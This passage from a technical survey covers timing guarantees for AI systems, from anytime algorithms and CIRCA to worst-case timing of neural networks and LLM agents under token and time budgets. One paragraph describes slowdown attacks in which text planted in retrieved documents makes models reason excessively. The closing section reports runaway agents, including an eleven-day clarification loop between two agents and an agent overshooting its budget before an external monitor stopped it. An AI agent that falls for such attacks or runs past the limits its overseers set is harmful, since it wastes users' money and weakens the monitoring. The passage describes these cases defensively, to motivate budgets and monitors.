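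The theorem assumes that the running times are correct. Russell and Subramanian leave learning them for later, and expect that "with some additional work" someone could derive similar limits for times estimated from the training episodes. A small error in time can do more harm than a small error in quality. If the medium procedure's quality is 0.49 instead of 0.5, the agent loses 0.01. If it takes 6.01 seconds instead of 5.99 and the deadline is 6 seconds, the agent loses the whole 0.5. The times observed in training episodes also don't bound how long later runs can take.

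### Programs that don't need to know the deadline

Someone who builds an agent may not know what kind of deadline it will face. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, propose using *anytime algorithms*. The system can interrupt these at any point and get a result whose usefulness depends on how long they have run. For example, a route planner might keep improving its best route until it is stopped. A *contract algorithm* must be given its time limit before it starts, and may have nothing useful to return if interrupted early.

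Russell and Zilberstein showed in 1991 how to turn a contract algorithm into an interruptible one, and Russell and Subramanian use the same construction. Their *universal program* runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the best result. In the example, no procedure finishes within 1 second, the quick procedure is best for 2 and 4 seconds, and the slow one is best for 8.

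This repetition wastes time, but a machine four times faster makes up for it. For any deadline $t$, the first limit on the list that is at least $t$ is less than $2t$. The limits up to and including that one total less than $4t$, so a machine four times faster finishes them all within $t$. On such a machine, the universal program has an answer worth 0.2 after 0.5 seconds and one worth 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. Running quick then medium on the original machine gives 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7.

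This leads to a weaker property, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program has this property if, for some factor $k$, it does at least as well in the worst case on a machine $k$ times faster as any other program does on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. Theorems 9 and 10 show that the universal program has this property for a family of time pressures at once. With a stochastic deadline, the program stops when the signal arrives, but under other time pressures it needs a target quality at which to stop.

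Real-time engineers can't ignore constant factors, as computer scientists often do when they compare algorithms. For the X-29's control loop, a factor of four is the difference between 25 ms and 100 ms. A chip with four times the clock rate may not run a program four times faster, because the time to fetch data from memory hardly changes. To use the theorem on real hardware, engineers would need timing bounds on the new machine that are a quarter of those on the old one.

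With an anytime algorithm, engineers don't have to bound the time the whole search takes, but they still have to bound the time before the first usable answer and the time the algorithm takes to stop. They also need to know how good the answer will be when it stops.

When an agent has several problems to think about, it must divide its time among them. Boddy and Dean (1994) studied this as *deliberation scheduling*. *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire* (Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, 2019) describes Boddy and Dean's method, which starts at the latest deadline and works backwards, giving time to whichever problem gains most from it. It finds the best division when each extra second on a problem gains no more than the second before.

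Suppose problem A is due at 4 seconds and gains 5 points per second for its first 3 seconds of work, then 1 point per second. Problem B is due at 10 seconds and gains 3 points per second for its first 8 seconds of work. The best schedule is to work on A for 3 seconds and then on B for 7, because the fourth second adds 3 points if spent on B and only 1 if spent on A, and only B can still gain points after that. This gives 36 points in total, while working on A until its deadline would give 34.

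This method requires a *performance profile* for each algorithm, which shows the expected quality of its result after each amount of time. A profile based on averages doesn't guarantee the quality of a particular run, and the average may not be the right one for the situation. *The Challenges of Real-Time AI* (Musliner, Hendler and colleagues, 1994) describes a computer that plans treatment in intensive care, where the value of a plan produced in a given time depends on the patient. If a patient is struggling to breathe, an incomplete plan is very useful because it would start by increasing the respirator pressure and calling for help. If the patient is stable, acting on an incomplete plan would be unwise.

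### Three ways to combine planning with deadlines

This survey, by researchers from both AI and real-time computing, describes three ways to combine the two fields. An abridged version appeared in *IEEE Computer* in 1995.

Engineers can put the AI program inside a real-time system and make it meet deadlines like any other task. But a search for a plan can take vastly longer in the worst case than on average. If the schedule reserves time for the worst case, the processor is idle for most of that time, or the tasks may not fit in the schedule at all. Engineers can reduce the variation by limiting how far ahead the search looks or by removing parts of the search that can't contain a solution. They can also use an anytime algorithm or replace search with fixed reactions. All these methods make the timing easier to predict by restricting how much reasoning the agent can do.

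Designers can instead add fast reflexes that interrupt an ordinary AI system's slower reasoning in an emergency. This doesn't guarantee a response time if the system first has to search its rules to discover that a reflex applies, because the search has no known time limit, even though the reflex itself may take only a few milliseconds.

The third way is to run the two parts separately. The AI part decides what the real-time part should do, but the real-time part never waits for it. Musliner and colleagues call this being "intelligent about real-time" instead of "intelligent in real-time".

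### Guaranteed reactions beside an unpredictable planner

The *Cooperative Intelligent Real-time Control Architecture* (CIRCA) takes this third approach. *World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans* (Musliner, Durfee and Shin, 1995) illustrates it with a simulated robot arm that packs parts from a conveyor belt into a box. The arm fails if a part falls off the belt, or if it doesn't press a button in time after a warning light comes on.

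CIRCA's planner builds a set of reactions, each with a test and an action. One reaction checks whether the arm is holding a rectangular part and, if so, puts it in the box. The test takes at most 0.2 seconds and the action at most 2.5. CIRCA calculates that the reaction must run at least every 11.2 seconds so that the arm deals with each part before the next one arrives. In the worst case, the arm picks up the part just after the test, so the action finishes 11.2 + 0.2 + 2.5 = 13.9 seconds later.

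CIRCA derives tasks and their deadlines from a model of the world, whereas in ordinary schedulability analysis people supply them. The model lists the states the world can be in, the events that can happen at any moment, the processes that take at least a certain time, and a failure state. For each path that leads to failure, CIRCA looks for a reaction that, even at its slowest, will interrupt the path in time. A scheduler then checks whether the real-time computer can run all the necessary reactions often enough.

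If the necessary reactions fit, CIRCA guarantees them. Other useful reactions go on a best-effort list. When a guaranteed reaction's test fails, its action doesn't run, and a best-effort reaction may use the time reserved for it. If the necessary reactions don't fit, CIRCA detects this before it starts and can change the task, for example by slowing the conveyor. An agent that simply reacts as fast as it can doesn't detect the problem in advance.

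The planner itself has no deadline. When a part with an unfamiliar shape arrives, the current reactions put it on a table while the planner works out how to pack it. The arm can safely continue this way for as long as the planner needs, if the table has room. CIRCA changes plans only in a state that both the old plan and the new one can handle. A mobile robot, for instance, would stop before switching plans.

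As in the Simplex architecture, the safety argument covers a simple part of the system and leaves the complex part unrestricted. CIRCA does not guarantee that the planner will ever finish, or that the arm will achieve goals that aren't necessary for safety. It also needs states in which the system can safely wait, which a robot arm has but an unstable aircraft may not. Musliner and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees are "only as good as its environment model". If parts arrive closer together than the model allows, one can fall even though every reaction runs on time. They argue that engineers should still prove what they can, because uncertainty about the world doesn't justify adding avoidable failures.

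### Planning while the options expire

CIRCA avoids the problem by ensuring that the agent can take longer to plan without harm. This is impossible when someone is planning a journey and the bus is about to leave. Shperberg and colleagues study an agent with several unfinished plans, each with its own expiry time. If two plans each need 5 more minutes of work and both expire in 6 minutes, the agent should work on only one, because dividing the time equally would finish neither.

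In their model, the agent knows how likely each plan is to need a given amount of work and how likely it is to expire by a given time. The agent tries to maximize the probability of completing at least one plan in time. They prove that finding the best schedule is NP-hard even when the agent knows every deadline exactly, so there is probably no method that is fast in all cases. But when the deadlines are known and each extra minute spent on a plan reduces the logarithm of its failure probability by no more than the previous minute did, the problem is equivalent to a form of deliberation scheduling and has a fast solution.

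For other cases, they propose a simple rule. If plan $i$ has a probability $f_i$ of being ready in time after $e_i$ minutes of uninterrupted work, its score is

$$\frac{-\ln(1 - f_i)}{e_i},$$

and the agent works on the plan with the highest score. The logarithm appears because the failure probabilities of independent plans multiply. A plan with a 50 per cent chance after 4 minutes scores 0.173, and one with an 80 per cent chance after 10 minutes scores 0.161, so the agent starts with the first. It recalculates the scores as it goes. The full rule also has a term that favours earlier deadlines, but the version that did best in the tests gave this term no weight.

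Across all the tests, this rule completed a plan in time in 77 per cent of runs on average, compared with 36 per cent for taking turns and 38 per cent for choosing at random. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Shperberg and colleagues tried several settings and reported only the best. They also tested the rule on its own, not inside a working planner, where new unfinished plans keep appearing during the search. The model leaves out the time the agent spends calculating scores.

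Later researchers extended this work to agents that can start acting before the plan is complete, as in *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (2023) and *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024). *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024) applies the approach to robotics.

These methods also need information about running times, but as probabilities. For some tests, Shperberg and colleagues took these from the search trees of an existing planner, counting how many nodes each search had to expand before it reached the goal. To convert these counts to seconds, an engineer would need to know how long each expansion takes on the actual machine, just as the timing analyser for CompCert needs a time for each instruction. Even then, the result would be how often a search finishes in time, not the longest it can take. An agent can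 therefore choose the schedule with the best chance of success and still have no plan when the last option expires, so it needs a safe action ready for that moment.

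## Can the running time of a neural network be bounded?

A trained neural network usually does the same amount of work for every input, so its running time is often easier to bound than that of hand-written code. A search for a plan, by contrast, may take a few steps or millions, depending on the problem.

A *feed-forward* network passes its input through a fixed series of layers. In a *dense* layer, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. With 256 inputs $x_i$ and 128 outputs $y_j$, the layer computes

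$$y_j = f\left(b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{256} w_{ij}x_i\right),$$

where the weights $w_{ij}$ and offsets $b_j$ come from training, and $f$ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

The program needs two nested loops. The outer loop runs 128 times, once for each output, and on each pass the inner loop runs 256 times, once for each input. That makes 32,768 multiply-and-add steps, whatever the values of the inputs and weights. At 2 cycles per step, the layer takes 65,536 cycles, or about 0.33 ms at 200 MHz, not counting memory delays.

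The analyst can also count the memory accesses, because the program reads the weights in the same order every time. If each weight takes 4 bytes and a cache line holds 64 bytes, the weights fill 2,048 lines. If every line causes one miss of 40 cycles, loading the weights adds 81,920 cycles and brings the total to 0.74 ms.

Only the function $f$ involves a choice that depends on the input. If replacing a negative number takes 3 cycles longer than keeping a positive one, the 128 choices can change the total by at most 384 cycles, or less than 1 per cent. In the sensor routine, the choice of branch could double the running time from 300 to 600 cycles.

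In *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*, Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020) bounded the running time of a network that steers a small racing car. The car needs a command every 100 ms, during which it travels 24 cm at top speed. Static analysis gave a bound of 82.83 ms on Patmos, a processor designed for predictable timing, running at 50 MHz. The network has 24,320 connections, so the bound is about 170 cycles per connection, far more than the 2 cycles assumed above.

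That bound applies to a version that uses fixed-point numbers, which keep the decimal point in one place. With floating-point numbers, the bound was 3,235 ms, more than 30 times the deadline. Pearce and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting how long floating-point calculations take. A fixed number of steps gives a tight bound only if the analyst can also tightly bound the time each step takes.

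Memory can make a bound loose even when every loop has a constant limit. In *Time-predictable Deep Noise Suppression on an Edge Device*, Cerioli, Strøm and colleagues analysed a network that removes background noise from speech. The network carries information from one short piece of sound to the next, but does the same work on each piece. On Patmos, the bound was 64.4 million cycles, about 2.25 times the measured 28.6 million. The analyser couldn't determine the address of any access that went through the data cache, so it treated all 1.7 million reads as misses. These accesses account for 57 per cent of the bound.

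The bound is 0.8 seconds at the processor's clock speed of 80 MHz. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that the network meets its deadline, but they don't say what the deadline is. A delay of 0.8 seconds would be long for a headset.

### From a trained network to code that a tool can analyse

Constant loop limits help only if the timing analyser can find them in the executable. Many libraries use one general program to run any network and read the number and size of the layers from a file, so the loop limits aren't in the executable. Keras2C, a tool by Pearce and colleagues, instead generates C code for each network, with every size as a constant. The code runs without an operating system.

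*ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for aircraft software that turns a trained neural network into C code. The code is designed to compute the same function as the network and to have a running time that a static analyser, OTAWA, can bound. The tool orders the layers so that each comes after those that supply its input, then fills in a C template for each one. The generated program reserves its memory in advance. A reviewer can trace each piece of code back to a layer in the network's description, which matters for certification as much as the timing does.

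Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, divide a network's layers among several cores. A fixed schedule assigns each layer to a core, and the cores exchange results through shared memory. A core that needs a result checks a flag repeatedly until the result is ready. This waiting loop has no constant limit, so the analysis bounds the wait using the other core's running time. At each exchange, it adds up the time bounds for each core's work so far and assumes that both cores continue from the later time.

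They tried this on an image-recognition network based on GoogLeNet, parts of which split into four independent branches. The bound fell by only 8 per cent, from 29.0 billion cycles on one core to 26.8 billion on four, because two early layers make up 83 per cent of the single-core bound and the schedule doesn't divide them. In the part with branches, the bound fell by 46 per cent.

These bounds don't apply to the chip the researchers ran the code on. OTAWA had no model of that chip, which has four ARM Cortex-A15 cores, so they calculated the bounds for a simpler ARM processor. They also added a margin for interference between cores instead of analysing it. In measurements on the real chip, the cores slowed each other heavily while loading the input. One layer took far longer in one of its ten runs than in the other nine, and the researchers don't explain why.

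### What ordinary inference libraries do

Most developers run their networks with a ready-made library, called an *inference engine*, that is designed to be fast on average. Pearce and colleagues compared their generated code with one such engine, TensorFlow Lite, on a Raspberry Pi. They ran each network a million times on random inputs and left out TensorFlow Lite's first 100 runs, which were slow. All times are in milliseconds.

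| Network | Connections | TensorFlow Lite, average | TensorFlow Lite, longest | Generated C, average | Generated C, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 9 | 0.027 | 15.10 | 0.0023 | 0.06 |
| Wolf | 840 | 0.048 | 13.07 | 0.037 | 0.13 |
| Racing car | 24,320 | 0.096 | 2.269 | 0.98 | 1.401 |

TensorFlow Lite was about ten times faster on average for the racing car, but its slowest run took 24 times its average. The paper labels the longest times "WCET", although they are only the longest times measured. Neither version has a sound bound on its running time on the Raspberry Pi.

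Ackva and Schulz (2025), in *ANIRA*, searched three engines for the causes of such delays. They were concerned with audio software, which must deliver each block of sound before the previous one finishes playing. They ran three small networks 50 times each, using a tool that detects operations that take an unpredictable amount of time. One engine, ONNX Runtime, couldn't run the network that keeps information between blocks.

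All the engines requested or released memory while running a network. A request takes an unpredictable amount of time because the system has to search for a free block, and the length of the search depends on earlier requests. LibTorch also took locks, and on its first run of one network it opened files and put itself to sleep. The first runs usually had the most violations, but the violations never stopped completely. Earlier researchers had found all the engines safe after the first run. Ackva and Schulz suggest that the results may differ because they used more complex networks and a different way of detecting violations.

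Their remedy, a library called anira, runs the network on separate threads, outside the time-critical audio thread, which collects the results later. This adds a delay that has to cover the longest time the network needs, rounded up to a whole number of sound blocks. If a block lasts 1.33 ms and the network takes at most 2.1 ms, the delay is two blocks, or about 2.7 ms. The tests found no unpredictable operations in the audio thread, but the 2.1 ms would come from benchmarks, so a run could take longer. The audio thread would then carry on without the result, and the listener might hear a gap.

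### Why graphics processors are hard to bound

A graphics processor (GPU) suits neural networks because it performs thousands of small calculations at once. The number of calculations is still fixed, but outsiders can't build a sound machine model because Nvidia, the main manufacturer, doesn't publish the full rules for scheduling work on its GPUs. The calculations also compete for memory, and other processes may be using the same GPU.

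Engineers can try to keep processes apart with Nvidia's partitioning methods. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) tests these methods on a large data-centre GPU, the A100, and on two small Jetson Orin computers. *Multi-Instance GPU* (MIG) divides both the processing units and the memory, but the Jetsons don't support it. *Green Contexts* reserve processing units for a process but leave the memory and its connections shared.

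For each of six image-recognition networks, they first looked for the highest rate at which every run finished before the next was due. They accepted a rate after three batches of 1,000 runs without a timeout and called the corresponding time "guaranteed", although it is only an observed limit. If timeouts happen at random, 3,000 runs without one show with 99 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 1 run in 650 is late.

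They then ran one process at this rate while a second process ran the same network at a gradually increasing rate. With MIG on the A100, a medium-sized network had almost no timeouts, but a large one had some when the second process ran fast. Martín and colleagues conclude that even MIG doesn't isolate processes completely. Partitioning also reduces the rate at which a network can process images. ViT-B/16, a medium-sized network, could process 95 images per second with the whole GPU and 76 in a partition with three of its seven sections.

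Green Contexts isolated processes poorly on the smaller Jetson, the Orin Nano. Running two networks together brought the computer close to its power limit of about 20 watts, and the GPU's clock sometimes dropped to nearly half its maximum rate. When the researchers repeated the test on the larger Orin AGX, with more power available and the clock fixed at 1.02 GHz, timeouts almost disappeared. A bound in cycles is therefore not enough to bound the running time if the clock can slow down. At half the clock rate, the dense layer's 65,536 cycles would take 0.66 ms instead of 0.33 ms.

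Running the network on the ordinary processor of the same chip can be worse. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) timed a network on both parts of a Jetson Orin Nano Super while other programs loaded the computer. The test assumed a medical device that needs a result every 100 ms. The table gives the ordinary processor's times in milliseconds, from 5,000 runs at each load. The *99th percentile* is the time that 99 per cent of runs don't exceed.

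| Other work on the computer | Mean | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 18.6 |
| Processor load of 25% | 33.4 | 111.4 |
| Processor load of 75% | 73.7 | 122.1 |
| Processor, memory, disk and Bluetooth together | 104.0 | 165.1 |

At a load of 25 per cent, the mean running time is a third of the limit, but at least 1 run in 100 is late. At ten runs a second, that is a late result about every ten seconds. The network's answers hardly changed, so testing accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

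On the GPU, the mean stayed near 10.6 ms and the 99th percentile at 10.9 ms. Swami cautions that the two versions used different software and numerical precision, so the hardware may not account for the whole difference. Up to four other GPU processes didn't slow the network either, which seems to contradict the results of Martín and colleagues on a similar board. The results probably differ because Swami's network ran only ten times a second and left the GPU free about 90 per cent of the time, while Martín and colleagues ran theirs as fast as it could go. Neither experiment provides an upper bound on the network's running time.

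### Chips designed for predictable timing

Specialised hardware can make the running time of a network predictable by giving each stage a fixed number of cycles. *FALCON* (2026) applies this to a network that uses six car cameras to work out which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. It runs on a chip with circuits that engineers can configure. Operations that the chip's standard neural-network unit can't perform get circuits of their own, because moving them to the ordinary processor would make their timing irregular. The bound is

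$$T = T_{\text{host}} + \sum_s \frac{C_s}{f_s} + T_{\text{transfer}},$$

where stage $s$ takes $C_s$ cycles at clock rate $f_s$ for every input. The bound is sound only if the times for the host processor and for data transfer are sound too. A watchdog enforces the deadline in case something takes longer.

Papers on such hardware often report how little the running time varies, which is weaker evidence than a bound because low variation makes a long delay less likely without ruling it out. *AEG* (2026) describes software that controls an accelerator directly, without an operating system. The standard deviation of the running time was 0.03 per cent of the mean, compared with 0.63 per cent for the manufacturer's software. But a million runs would also have a standard deviation of 0.03 per cent of the mean if one took 13 ms and the rest took 10 ms.

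*MultiVic* (Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues, 2025) presents a processor that removes most causes of variation in running time. Each worker core can access only its own small memory, so the worker cores can't delay one another. A separate management core moves data between these memories and the main memory on a schedule fixed before the program runs. Each small memory has two connections, so the management core can load new data while the worker core computes.

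MultiVic's timetable can give the whole memory connection to whichever core needs data next, whereas a time-division bus gives each core a slot whether it needs one or not. Main memory is the only part whose response time varies, so the timetable has to reserve the worst-case time for each transfer. The worker cores have no timing anomalies, so engineers can bound each part separately and combine the results.

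Kirschner and colleagues built versions with 2, 4, 8 and 16 cores on a configurable chip and had each multiply two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices 100 times. Sixteen cores needed fewer cycles than eight, but their wiring was so crowded that the clock had to run at 118 MHz instead of 168 MHz. At these rates, the median run would take 4.65 seconds on sixteen cores and 4.33 seconds on eight. The real times may be longer, because the researchers counted cycles at 100 MHz and main memory doesn't speed up with the clock.

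The running time varied very little, but the paper gives only medians and standard deviations and does not calculate a bound. The researchers wrote the benchmark by hand and had not yet run a whole network, because the compiler for that was left to future work. The eight-core version performed only about 1.5 multiply-and-add steps per cycle, so the prototype is far slower than a GPU.

Commercial chips show that the principle can work for much larger networks, though it can take a lot of hardware. The company Groq designed a processor whose compiler decides in advance when each instruction runs and when each piece of data moves. The processor has no caches and keeps a network's weights in about 230 megabytes of on-chip memory. A network with 70 billion weights of one byte each would need more than 300 such chips for the weights alone. The fixed timing covers only the work on the chips, so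 a request that has to queue first can still be late.

### Networks whose work depends on the input

MultiVic's timetable works only if the data follow the same route for every input. Some designs vary the route to save time on average, so engineers have to assume the slowest one.

The simplest case is a chip that skips multiplications by zero. If 60 per cent of the values entering the dense layer are zero, skipping them could cut the 65,536 cycles to about 26,000. But another input may produce no zeros there, so the bound must still be at least 65,536 cycles, plus any time spent checking for zeros.

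A network with *early exits* can stop as soon as it is confident of its answer. Suppose it has four blocks of layers that take 5 ms each, and a check after each of the first three that takes 0.2 ms. If 70 per cent of inputs stop after the first check and the rest go through every block, the average is

$$0.7 \times 5.2 + 0.3 \times 20.6 = 9.8\ \text{ms}.$$

The same network without exits always takes 20 ms. The exits halve the average running time but raise the bound to 20.6 ms, and schedulability analysis has to use the bound.

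Exits are more useful for hard deadlines if elapsed time determines when the network stops. The network then works like an anytime algorithm, with a first answer after 5.2 ms and possibly better ones later. With a budget of 11 ms, it can always finish two blocks and their checks, which take 10.4 ms.

*Conditional routing* sends each input to only some of a network's subnetworks, called *experts*. If the network always uses two of eight equally sized experts, the number of calculations is constant, but the memory delay may vary because the fast memory may hold only some of the experts. The bound then has to include the time to load both chosen experts from main memory.

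The problem is greater when the experts run on different cores. Suppose eight inputs arrive together, each needs one expert, and each of the eight experts has its own core. If each input goes to a different expert, all finish after one expert's running time. If they all go to the same expert, the last one finishes after eight times as long, while the other seven cores are idle. A limit of two inputs per expert lowers the bound to twice one expert's running time, but the system then needs another way to handle inputs over the limit.

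In all these designs, a bound still exists because the network has a longest route through it. A language model runs the network again for each new piece of text it writes, so the total running time also depends on how much it writes.

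## Can an agent built on a language model be held to a deadline?

A language model writes its answer one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. On a dedicated machine, engineers could in principle bound the time for one token as they would for any other neural network. But the program keeps running the network until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer, and engineers can't tell from the code how soon that will happen.

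An agent adds a second loop around this one. In the most common design, called ReAct, the model takes the task as input, then generates reasoning and a call to a *tool*, such as a web search or a compiler. Another program runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model generates a final answer. The model's output determines when both loops end, so static analysis has useful loop limits only if someone imposes them from outside.

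### Where the time goes

*Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) treats each call to a model as a wait for the first token followed by a steady stream of the others, and then adds the time for tools. For a run of $K$ steps, this gives

$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\phi_k + \frac{o_k}{\rho_k} + \ell_k\right).$$

| Term | What determines it | Limit if nobody imposes one |
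|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token, $\phi_k$ | The queue on the server and the length of the prompt | None on a shared server |
| Tokens written, $o_k$ | The model's output | The model's maximum length, which is often very large |
| Tokens per second, $\rho_k$ | The hardware and how many requests share it | No guaranteed minimum on a shared server |
| Tool time, $\ell_k$ | The program or website that the agent calls | Usually none |
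| Number of steps, $K$ | The model's output | Usually none |

The prompt grows at every step because it includes everything that has happened so far. If it starts at 5,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, the model receives 68,000 tokens in total over 8 calls and 585,000 over 30. Servers avoid processing most of this input again by caching intermediate results from earlier steps. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran agents on five sets of tasks with two medium-sized models on their own server. Between 85 and 99.5 per cent of the input came from the cache, so the models spent over 90 per cent of their time generating output.

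The cache helps only while it fits in memory. When the researchers ran 25 agents at once instead of 15, the share of input reused from the cache fell from 99 to 19 per cent. The time to read the prompt rose from 0.51 to 3.46 seconds, and each request's writing speed fell from 30 to 10 tokens a second. Engineers can't rule out this slow case on a server they share with other users, so a sound bound on response time has to assume it.

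In these experiments, the model accounted for 71 to 98 per cent of the running time, but that share depends heavily on the task. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, measured ten applications. In five of them, tools and other components took at least as much time as the model. For an agent that operates a desktop computer, the simulated desktop took over 70 per cent of the time. Some tools are usually quick but occasionally very slow. *SPORK* (2026) reports a median of 1.19 seconds for tool calls in a web-browsing test, but 1 call in 20 took 70 seconds or more.

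A tool can also be another agent, called a *subagent*. Yuan and colleagues found that, on one set of general research tasks, calls to subagents took between 322 and 916 seconds on average, depending on the model.

The number of steps varied even more, and longer reasoning at each step can shorten the whole run. On a set of data-analysis tasks, one model averaged 109 steps with its reasoning mode off and 18 with it on. Its longest run had 786 steps. With reasoning off, 95 per cent of its 2,757 attempts to edit a file failed, and it often just tried again.

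### A typical run and the longest permitted run

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model takes 1 second to start writing and 0.02 seconds for each token. A typical call of 300 tokens takes 7 seconds. If each tool takes 2 seconds and the agent finishes in 8 steps, the run takes

$$8 \times (7 + 2) = 72\ \text{seconds}.$$

To bound the running time, the engineers allow at most 2,000 tokens per call, 60 seconds per tool and 30 steps, with one tool call in each step. A call that reaches the token limit takes 41 seconds, so the bound is

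$$30 \times (41 + 60) = 3{,}030\ \text{seconds}.$$

The bound of 3,030 seconds is about 42 times the typical time. The limit on steps contributes a factor of 3.75, and the limits within each step contribute a factor of about 11. Airbus's bounds for its flight programs were only 25 to 50 per cent above the measured times. A schedule that reserved that long for the agent would leave about 98 per cent of the time unused in a typical run.

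The bound is sound only if the model never takes longer than 1 second to start or 0.02 seconds per token. If other users' requests cut the writing speed to a third, as they did on Yuan and colleagues' server, the longest call takes 121 seconds and the longest run takes 5,430 seconds.

The 60-second limit also has to apply to subagents. If each tool call could start a subagent with the same limits as its parent, the bound would be $30 \times (41 + 3{,}030)$ seconds, or more than 25 hours, even if subagents couldn't start agents of their own. But a 60-second limit would probably stop most subagents like those in Yuan and colleagues' research tasks before they finished.

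Ordinary tools can exceed the limit too. At least 1 in 20 of the web-browsing calls in *SPORK* would have exceeded a 60-second limit. If these delays are independent, about a third of 8-step runs would lose at least one tool result. The agent may also reach its last step without a usable answer.

### Predicting how long a task will take

Engineers could choose tighter limits if they knew roughly how long each task would take, but the time varies even when an agent repeats the same task. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent three times on one programming task. The runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and each changed different parts of the code. In their wider set of 144 tasks, agents often repeated the same test command, in one case 56 times in a row.

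In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 programming problems, four times each. The highest token count for a problem was on average about twice the lowest, and could be as much as 30 times the lowest. Four runs can easily miss the longest possible run, so the true range is probably wider.

For a given problem, accuracy was highest at an intermediate cost, not in the longest runs. The expensive runs tended to view and edit the same files repeatedly. A limit that stops only unusually long runs may therefore lose few correct answers.

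But it is hard to tell in advance what counts as an unusually long run. Human ratings of a problem's difficulty only weakly predicted how many tokens it needed. The models' own predictions were generally too low and correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most.

Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, trained a separate program to forecast how many tokens an agent would use and to update the forecast after each call. For one model on programming tasks, the average error was 144,000 tokens before the run began and 80,000 for the updated forecasts. On a set of tasks that they repeated many times, the intervals forecast at the start were designed to contain 90 per cent of outcomes but contained only 82 per cent. Such a forecast can help a company plan its capacity, but it is a statistical estimate and does not set an upper bound on the tokens an agent will use.

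Forecasts based on ordinary tasks also fail if somebody deliberately slows the model down. *OverThink* (2025) and *CODE* (2026) describe how text written to do this can make models reason for much longer than a question needs, which increases both cost and delay. An agent may come across such text in documents it retrieves. In the invented example, an attacker could stretch a call from 7 seconds to 41, the longest the token limit allows. Because an attacker can cause the worst case at will, it can no longer be treated as an unlikely coincidence.

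### Accuracy under a token limit

Asking a model to be brief does not impose a limit. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, used an average of 433 reasoning tokens when the prompt asked for at most 256. When the prompt allowed 1,024, it used 735. OpenAI's help pages also distinguish between a "verbosity" setting, which influences how detailed an answer is, and a setting that caps the number of tokens.

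A token cap bounds the length of the output, but a reasoning model writes its reasoning before its answer, so the cap may leave no room for the answer. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) measured this on 1,319 school mathematics problems. With a cap of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B got 87.5 per cent right when it answered without extended reasoning and 18.0 per cent when it reasoned first. The cap cut off 98.6 per cent of the responses in which it reasoned first.

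With a cap of 512 tokens, the model finished 37 per cent of its reasoned answers, and 99 per cent of those were correct. Only 32 per cent of the unfinished answers were correct, even though the researchers accepted a number from the incomplete text when they could find one. The model was therefore reasoning well but often reached the cap before it finished. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), a cap of 1,024 tokens reduced another model's accuracy from 72 to 53 per cent.

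A gentler method is to stop the reasoning at a limit and make the model answer from what it has so far. *ThinkBit* (2026) tested this on competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives similar figures for a larger model that answers questions about images, with a limit on its output length. The times in the table assume 0.02 seconds per token, as in the invented example.

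| Token limit | Time to reach it | Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | Skywork-R1V3, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 s | 74.2% | 61.6% |
| 2,000 | 40 s | 77.0% | 67.7% |
| 4,000 | 80 s | 82.4% | 72.3% |
| 8,000 | 160 s | 86.0% | 75.2% |
| 16,000 | 320 s | 90.0% | 76.0% |

When it is forced to answer, the model works much like an anytime algorithm, and these figures are its performance profile. The time is bounded if the forced answer has its own cap, but the accuracy is still an average over many questions. A short period of reasoning can also be worse than none. Skywork-R1V3 answered 68.9 per cent of the questions correctly with its reasoning mode off, more than it did with a limit of 1,000 or 2,000 tokens.

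Training can help a model use its budget well. *BudgetThinker* (2025) inserts markers into the text that show how much of the model's budget is left. Accuracy improved by an average of 4.2 per cent over the original model, and more answers finished within the limit. *Timely Machine* (2026) instead trains a model to check the remaining time with a tool. With a quarter less time, this model finished more tasks on time than the untrained Qwen3-8B, but this did little to improve its accuracy on harder questions. Both methods make late answers rarer, but the system still needs a cutoff to guarantee that it stops.

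### Budgets for the whole run

*Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide for users of Anthropic's agents, warns that an unattended agent may retry an unreliable test until morning. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites a more expensive case, in which two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill.

Ye and Tan propose giving each agent a formal contract that states its task, its permitted tools, what counts as success, and its limits on tokens, calls, money and time. A monitor outside the agent checks these limits between actions and stops the agent if it has exceeded one. The number of tokens a call uses isn't available to the monitor until the call ends, so the agent can exceed its token limit by up to the number used in one call. In one experiment, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the monitor stopped it.

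Commercial products have the same gap. Anthropic's *Session budgets* says that the platform stops sending requests to the model once spending reaches the limit, but lets the current request finish. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a softer control, meant to help the model pace its work and finish in an orderly way. OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, notes that this control is advisory, not a hard cap.

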